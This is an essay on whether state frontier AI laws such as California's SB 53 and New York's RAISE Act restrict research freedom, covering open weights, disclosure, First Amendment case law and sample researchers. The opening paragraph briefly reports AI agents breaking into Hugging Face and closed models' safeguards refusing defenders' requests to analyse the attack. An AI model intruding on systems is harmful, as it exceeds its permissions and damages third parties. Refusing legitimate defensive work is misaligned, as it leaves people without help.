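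Misuse is also a serious reason for caution. Many open models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware quotes Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks their potential for harm outweighs their usefulness to security researchers. But open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analyzing the attack, and its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers.

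A company's safety argument can also serve its commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, when those models were undercutting both companies on price. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies probably had both safety and commercial concerns. When a company keeps a model closed, outsiders can't tell from that decision which concern mattered more.

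Open-model developers showed more concern about federal policy on Chinese models than about state disclosure laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked in July about possible sanctions over distillation, and officials considered limits on Chinese open-weight models. Such limits could do American academics more harm than SB 53, because many of the strongest models they can download are Chinese.

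Twenty-five companies and organizations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that researchers and defenders need open models to find weaknesses. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", fund computing for researchers and start-ups, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Slater reports more than 250 by September. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter's release. Anthropic had not signed by 29 July, although it said it opposed a ban.

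The letter does not mention SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. This is modest evidence that the signatories did not see the laws as a pressing threat to open models, especially since Hugging Face, Mozilla and Y Combinator had all criticized SB 1047. The evidence is not stronger because the letter was aimed at Washington and many signatories have never trained a model near the threshold.

### How much AI companies publish

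AI companies began withholding technical details long before California passed its frontier AI law. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, nearly six months before Newsom signed SB 53, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back some generative AI research for six months. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the aim was to protect Google's lead.

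The Foundation Model Transparency Index supports the same conclusion. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because changes in the questions and the list of companies may account for some of the drop. But the 2025 edition predates SB 53's duties, so the laws could have contributed only if companies were reacting to them in advance.

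A further decline in 2026 is possible, but nobody appears to have published a study that could detect it. A good study would classify papers by subject instead of only counting them, because a company can publish hundreds of papers a year on subjects of little commercial value while withholding the few that explain how it trains its best models. It would also compare companies covered by the laws with similar ones below the threshold, starting in 2022 or earlier so that the existing decline is visible.

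### Academic research and public computing

AI research showed no sign of an overall decline before the laws took effect. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, received about 15,700 submissions to its main track in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025. These submissions come from all over the world, and most of the researchers behind them will never deal with a covered developer. The total could therefore rise even if researchers lost access to the largest models, and a fall would probably have some other cause.

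Funding is the most obvious cause, other than the laws, of changes in US academic research. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation by more than half. The foundation funds much of the country's academic computer science. That August, the foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to help the Allen Institute for AI build open models for science. A study of SB 53's effects on academic work would have to separate them from the effects of the proposed cut and the new funding.

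California and New York also promised academics computing power, which could offset some harm from regulation. California's CalCompute cluster is still being planned, depends on separate state funding, and appears to have no machines or academic users yet. Its consortium is supposed to try to place the cluster within the University of California.

New York is much further ahead. Governor Hochul announced the Empire AI consortium in January 2024 with more than $400 million in planned public and private funding, and the state has since added the $90 million in capital grants mentioned earlier. Its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems, and its computers are at the University at Buffalo. The state set up Empire AI through its budget rather than the RAISE Act, and researchers from member institutions began using the first machine, Alpha,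 before the legislature passed the act.

Alpha has 96 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need more than 80 years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could do the medical fine-tuning in the earlier example, about 440 GPU-hours of work, in less than five hours. Academics can use machines of this size to modify and study large models but not to train them from scratch, so the machines are most useful if companies keep releasing weights.

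### Evidence from two other sciences

Researchers have so far measured the effects of federal rules on biology more carefully than those of the AI laws. In a 2010 paper in PNAS, Dias and colleagues studied American controls on dangerous microbes. After the 2001 attacks, Congress tightened the rules for "select agents", which include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Laboratories that held them had to register with the government, and staff with access had to pass security checks.

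The team compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using Klebsiella pneumoniae, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control. The number of papers and authors rose, as did collaboration between organizations, although some international work on anthrax shrank. But authors left the select-agent field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with the control, and each paper required roughly two to five times as much research funding.

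A count of papers alone can miss a decline in research efficiency. If a hypothetical field published 60 papers on $6 million before the rules and 90 papers on $30 million afterwards, its output would have risen by half, but its papers per million dollars would have fallen from ten to three.

The rules were probably not the only cause. The government greatly increased spending on biodefense after 2001, and some of that money paid for buildings and equipment that would not lead to papers for years. The select-agent rules also resemble a licensing system more than a disclosure law. They applied to the scientists doing the research, whereas SB 53 places no duties on an academic who downloads and studies someone else's model. The twofold to fivefold figure therefore can't be used to predict SB 53's cost to researchers. The comparison is more useful as a reason to measure cost and staff turnover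 as well as the number of papers or models.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) studied President George W. Bush's August 2001 decision to limit federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and use new lines with private or state money. The study tracked later papers that cited important early work in the field, and used difference-in-differences to compare American output with the output predicted from trends abroad and in comparable areas of biology.

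American scientists published 35% to 40% fewer papers than the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which output recovered, mainly because of researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators. The effect was therefore uneven, and less well-connected scientists found it harder to work around the policy.

The stem-cell policy took federal money away from research, which the state AI laws don't do, and this is the most important difference for the size of the effect. But stem-cell scientists depended on cell lines much as many AI researchers depend on open weights, and a shortage of either can hold back people who have broken no rule. If a covered company withheld a large model because of SB 53, academics at wealthy universities might still get access through a partnership with the company, while those elsewhere would have to use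 older or smaller models. A study of only leading universities would miss that loss, and one that ended after a year or two could not show whether it would last.

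## Should the laws be classed as restrictions on research freedom?

For the most part, they should not. SB 53 requires a few developers to publish information and bear some costs, but it doesn't let the state decide what anyone may study, train or publish. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have gone further by forbidding some releases of model weights. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 are harder to classify because they require a large developer to file a statement with the state before developing a frontier model.

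### What research freedom protects

Most countries have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Article 15(3) commits them to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The United States signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it, so a researcher probably could not use it to challenge a state law in an American court. It is more useful here as a widely accepted statement of the principle of research freedom.

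In 2020, the UN committee that monitors the treaty explained the phrase to mean that scientists should be able to set the aims and methods of their research, cooperate with others, and reach conclusions without undue influence. The treaty allows limits, provided that they have a basis in law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only the general welfare. These conditions would easily permit a rule on the safe storage of anthrax but not a ban on studying a government's past crimes.

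Although the US Constitution doesn't mention research, John Robertson, an American law professor, argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1977) that the First Amendment protects it. Scientists can't publish findings they were never allowed to make, so a state that could forbid experiments could suppress ideas without censoring papers. On Robertson's account, the state may not stop research because it fears the findings, but it may regulate methods to protect people, such as patients in a drug trial. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the Constitution protects a right to research.

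Robertson's distinction is hard to apply to AI because training a large model is a method, but for some questions it is the only one. Someone who wants to know which abilities appear between 10^25 and 10^26 operations needs a model trained at that scale. If a state made such training runs impossible, it would prevent research on that question even if its rule covered only the method. A rule about methods can therefore restrict research freedom, depending on how much research remains possible under it.

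### Five kinds of state action

A state can interfere with research in at least five ways:

- **Banning a line of inquiry.** South Dakota forbids research that destroys human embryos.
- **Banning publication.** In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.
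- **Requiring permission first.** An ethics board must approve most medical experiments on people before they begin.
- **Adding cost.** Rules on housing laboratory animals make experiments more expensive without choosing their subject.
- **Compelling disclosure.** Federal law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results, including the failures.

Bans on inquiry or publication nearly always restrict research freedom, although a few may be justified. A rule that requires permission also restricts it if an official can refuse or delay approval. The effect of a cost depends on its size, since a $500 fee changes little while a $50 million fee could end a field.

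Compelled disclosure can help research. Clinical trial registers exist partly because drug companies published their successes but not their failures. If every compelled disclosure counted as a restriction on research freedom, mandatory trial registration would count as one too, though it is one of the more useful reforms in medicine. Disclosure rules can still do harm, for example if they force scientists to reveal confidential sources or adopt a government's opinions.

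### Whether model weights are speech

If model weights are speech, a ban on releasing them is a ban on publication in the constitutional sense. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, and the closest cases concern ordinary computer code.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. Federal export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, which the department refused for both the code and his academic paper about it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never ruled on it again, so *Bernstein* has no legal force,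 though other judges have often cited it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

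In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights fall outside even this protection. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights, which mostly serve to run the model on a computer. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

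Rozenshtein concedes some exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, and someone might post weights as a protest against regulation. He answers the objection that weights are scientific data by arguing that people mainly use them to run models, not to describe the world. His argument does not extend to academic research or to the readable code that developers use to build models.

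Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues by contrast that laws on the size, development or release of language models, including SB 1047, should have to pass the strictest constitutional test. In his view, a model's weights encode a body of human speech that its developers selected and arranged, and courts protect that sort of editorial judgment. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He considers it irrelevant that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the data in a digital image file either. He would let governments regulate AI algorithms more freely.

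The image comparison is Paradis's best argument, but it is incomplete. Unlike an image file, which reproduces one picture that somebody chose, a model can produce endless outputs that nobody chose, many of them contradictory. Paradis acknowledges a similar difference but replies that existing doctrine doesn't make it relevant. Rozenshtein's test is also weak, because it depends on the main use of weights in general, and for a scientist who studies the inside of a model, the weights are the object of research. A court that applied the test might give weights released for science no more protection than a commercial chatbot's.

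Even if weights are speech, a court might review a compute threshold as leniently as the Second Circuit reviewed the order in *Corley*, because the threshold applies equally to models of every viewpoint. SB 1047's release ban would have been more vulnerable because it depended partly on what information a model could provide, such as how to make a weapon, and judges are more suspicious of rules that depend on content.

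### When a state can make a company speak

The enacted laws mostly compel companies to speak, which raises a different constitutional question. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass.
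- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The last test is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that in his ads.

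In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to tell clients about state services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but its subject was controversial. After the ruling, companies could argue that even an accurate required disclosure was too controversial for lenient review.

The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and other categories the state listed. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies take positions on heated political questions. It suggested that California could still require them to publish their existing policies.

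A required disclosure can be controversial for scientific as well as political reasons. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have also struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's required notice about cell phone radiation despite similar disagreement. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with disclosures that call it dangerous.

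### xAI's lawsuit and the climate ruling

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

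On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints the central part of his reasoning. He reasoned that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help the public choose between xAI's model and a competitor's. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

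The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. If the court agreed in broad terms, the disclosure rules in all three frontier laws could be at risk, Transformer reports. But the ruling would bind federal courts only in the western states, so judges in New York and Illinois could disagree.

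A ruling on climate disclosure may be a better guide to SB 53 than xAI's case. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on a suit by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups against two California disclosure laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court let the state require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, treating those reports as factual commercial speech. But it found the state probably can't require them to report on climate-related financial risk. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the judges thought such reports required "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments", so they applied strict scrutiny.

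Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the blocked law required each company to publish a report on its climate-related risk and the measures it was taking to reduce that risk. A large developer's transparency report under SB 53 has much the same form but covers catastrophic risk instead. Neither law firm's summary makes this comparison, but a company challenging SB 53 could.

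California could reasonably answer that SB 53 lets the company choose its own tests and thresholds. The assessments also concern the company's own product, and a customer might reasonably want to know whether it helps people attack computer networks. But the company has to use the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree sharply about how likely such catastrophes are. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, should survive any of the three tests, while the risk summaries are more vulnerable to challenge.

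Courts might block a reporting requirement even if the reports are confidential. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that required online companies to assess risks to children, although companies had to give those assessments only to the attorney general, on request.

A company could win a compelled-speech case without anyone's research having been restricted, because the First Amendment also protects companies that would rather say nothing. If courts struck down SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries, companies would be freer, but outside scientists would know less about their models. Conversely, a state can do a field great harm by declining to fund it, without violating the Constitution. First Amendment cases alone therefore can't settle whether a law restricts research freedom.

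### Classifying the bills and laws

None of the five measures bans a line of inquiry. They differ mainly in whether they restrict releasing weights and in what a large developer must do before it starts training.

| Measure | Kinds of state action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Banning publication of some weights; adding substantial cost; compelling disclosure | A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to test, audit and secure its models |
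| First RAISE Act | Banning publication of some weights; adding cost; compelling disclosure | A similar release ban, with safety plans and incident reports |
| SB 53 | Compelling disclosure; adding modest cost | Published frameworks and transparency reports, with no state limit on training or release |
| Amended RAISE Act | Compelling disclosure; adding modest cost | As in California, plus a filing before development |
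| Illinois SB 315 | Compelling disclosure; adding somewhat more cost | As in New York, plus an annual audit |

SB 1047 should be classed with the bans on publication only if releasing a model's weights is a way of publishing research. For developers such as the Allen Institute for AI, it is, whatever a court decides about the First Amendment, because other scientists can't repeat or extend the work without the weights. But the bill's ban on release was conditional and did not cover papers. A company could have trained a dangerous model, studied it internally and published its findings, as long as it didn't release the weights.

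SB 1047 also did not require permission, because the developer judged the risk itself. This is an important legal difference from Bernstein's situation, in which an official could refuse permission. The practical difference may have been smaller for a cautious developer, because an official's approval settles the matter, while a developer under SB 1047 would have released its model without knowing whether a court would later agree with its judgment.

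SB 53 can stop a release only by holding a company to a limit in its own framework, which the company can change. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the only provision in the enacted laws that directly forbids speech. It is too narrow to change how the whole law is classed, but it matters to scientists who work for covered companies.

### Filing before development

The filing rule in the Illinois General Assembly's text and in New York's act is the hardest provision to classify. It applies before training begins, and a company may train a model purely to learn something, so on its face the state is setting a condition on an experiment.

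The Supreme Court has been hostile to similar conditions on speech, even mild ones. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), it struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to go door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free, and the mayor's office routinely issued it to anyone who filled in the form, but the Court still objected to citizens having to tell the government before they could speak to their neighbors. If training a model deserves the same protection as speaking to a neighbor, the ease of filing in Illinois shouldn't matter.

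That condition is doubtful. Robertson's theory treats an experiment as a means, and a training run that costs more than $100 million looks more like building a factory than knocking on a door. Publishing companies register with states too, and nobody regards that registration as a licence to publish. The agency also has no stated ground for refusing a complete statement.

The amounts are small for the companies concerned. If ten developers equally shared the cost of a $5 million-a-year state program, each would pay $500,000 a year, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. A company that trained for 100 days without filing would face daily penalties totaling $100,000, compared with perhaps $140 million for the training run.

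Requiring developers to get permission would be much more intrusive. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine two such proposals, requiring licenses for models and classifying AI research as secret, and find that the Constitution significantly limits what the government can do. Under licensing, a developer would have to satisfy an official about the model before going ahead, whereas the New York and Illinois agencies only need to know who the developer is.

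The filing rule adds cost and compels disclosure, but it has the form of a permission rule and could become one with little change to the text. Both statutes let the agency ask for more information on its forms. If an agency required a description of each planned training run, or treated a statement as incomplete until its staff were satisfied, companies would in effect need approval. Legislators could prevent this by making the statement due within, say, 30 days after training starts. The state would lose almost nothing, because a list of owners and contacts is just as useful a month later.

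### Three views of the laws

**One view is that any burden on building or releasing models restricts research.** On this view, a large model is both an instrument and a result of research, so a rule about making or sharing it is a rule about doing science. The Abundance Institute argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to a federal agency that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. In an article on a California chatbot law, the free-speech organization FIRE argues that developers' choices of training data and fine-tuning are protected expression. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants test cases to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is also protected.

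People who hold this view also have reason to worry that narrow laws could lead to broader ones. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller developers' models might one day be dangerous enough to need "additional legislation". A registration rule for ten rich companies could become the model for one that covers a thousand laboratories, and objecting would be easier at the start.

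These laws are safety rules for commercial products and don't restrict research. No state tells scientists which questions to ask, and almost no scientists will ever train a model above the threshold. Giving someone access to a model for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Governments require crash tests for cars, and we don't consider that a restriction on mechanical engineering. Disclosure also gives independent researchers facts they can't get otherwise. Even some free-speech advocates support disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief in the xAI case, presented in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues for substantial leeway for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

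**The answer depends on the provision and on who has to comply with it.** A single statute can contain a harmless form, a useful disclosure and a serious restriction, and the same compliance work can be trivial for one developer but an obstacle for another. On this view, a provision restricts research freedom if it lets the state prevent an inquiry or a publication, or if complying is burdensome enough to stop one in practice. This standard gives definite answers about particular provisions, which addresses the objection that "it depends" lets people avoid an answer.

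The provision-by-provision view holds up best when we try all three on actual researchers.

### A university laboratory

A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on medical records and publishes a paper has no duties under any enacted state frontier AI safety law if the narrow reading of "frontier developer" is right. People who hold the product view and people who judge each provision separately are then both correct about this laboratory.

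Defenders of the burden view would answer that the laboratory depends on other people's models. They are right to include indirect effects, but it matters whether the state caused them. If Meta withholds its weights to protect its business, the laboratory loses something useful, but the state has not interfered with anyone. If a state forbids Meta to release them, the laboratory has a better complaint, much as readers do when a government bans a book. American courts recognize a right to receive information as well as to share it. SB 1047 could have blocked such a release. SB 53 doesn't forbid it, so the laboratory would have to show that compliance costs led Meta to withhold the weights.

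The product view is less convincing if a private university in California trains a frontier model itself, because the university would then have legal duties without selling any AI product. Those duties would be a burden on research in the ordinary sense, even if a small one.

### A non-profit with an open frontier model

Suppose a non-profit with $30 million in revenue trains a model on donated computing time, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to publish the weights, code and training data so that any scientist can study a model of that size.

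The project's purpose was to release its model's weights, and SB 1047 would have forbidden that if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a restriction on research freedom, though it might still have been justified if the danger was real.

Under SB 53, the same non-profit has only the duties of a small developer, none of which limits what it may release. The filing rule in New York and Illinois doesn't apply to it either. People who count any burden as a restriction have to class SB 53 with SB 1047, and so overlook the difference that matters most to the non-profit.

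The product view also fits poorly because the non-profit has no customers and earns nothing from the model. Defenders of that view could fairly reply that giving a dangerous model away doesn't make it safer. But they would then be defending the law as a general safety rule, and couldn't claim that it doesn't restrict research.

The non-profit's status could also matter in court, because the more lenient tests for compelled disclosure apply to commercial speech, and an organization that gives a model away might argue that it isn't engaged in commerce. Many of the pregnancy centers in *NIFLA* offered their services free. A court that would uphold a disclosure rule for OpenAI might therefore apply strict scrutiny when the state imposed the same rule on a charity. But the required facts are so basic that the non-profit may not think a lawsuit worthwhile.

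### A company scientist with a risk finding

Now take one of the company scientists in the earlier virus example, whose results contradict her employer's transparency report. She wants to publish them.

She can do so even if no release is stopped and no model is registered, so the burden view, which focuses on models, does not account for her problem. Neither does the product view, because the ban on misleading statements could apply to her paper.

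A court would probably protect honest scientific research. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a company sued for false advertising over a journal article that reported unfavorable results for its drug. The Second Circuit held that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not grounds for such a claim if the article describes its data and methods accurately. The case concerned a different law, but its reasoning would apply well to a paper on AI risk, and SB 53's good-faith exception supports the same conclusion.

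A researcher at an AI company is more likely to be stopped from publishing by her employer than by the state. A company can usually tell its staff not to publish, and research freedom under Article 15(3) or the First Amendment gives her little help against a private employer. The frontier laws help her slightly, because the company's next transparency report must summarize her result if it came from an assessment under the company's framework. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois may also protect her if she goes to the authorities, but they don't cover submitting the result to a journal.

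Legislatures could remove most of the remaining risk by adding one sentence that exempts research papers from the ban on misleading statements if the papers accurately describe their data and methods.
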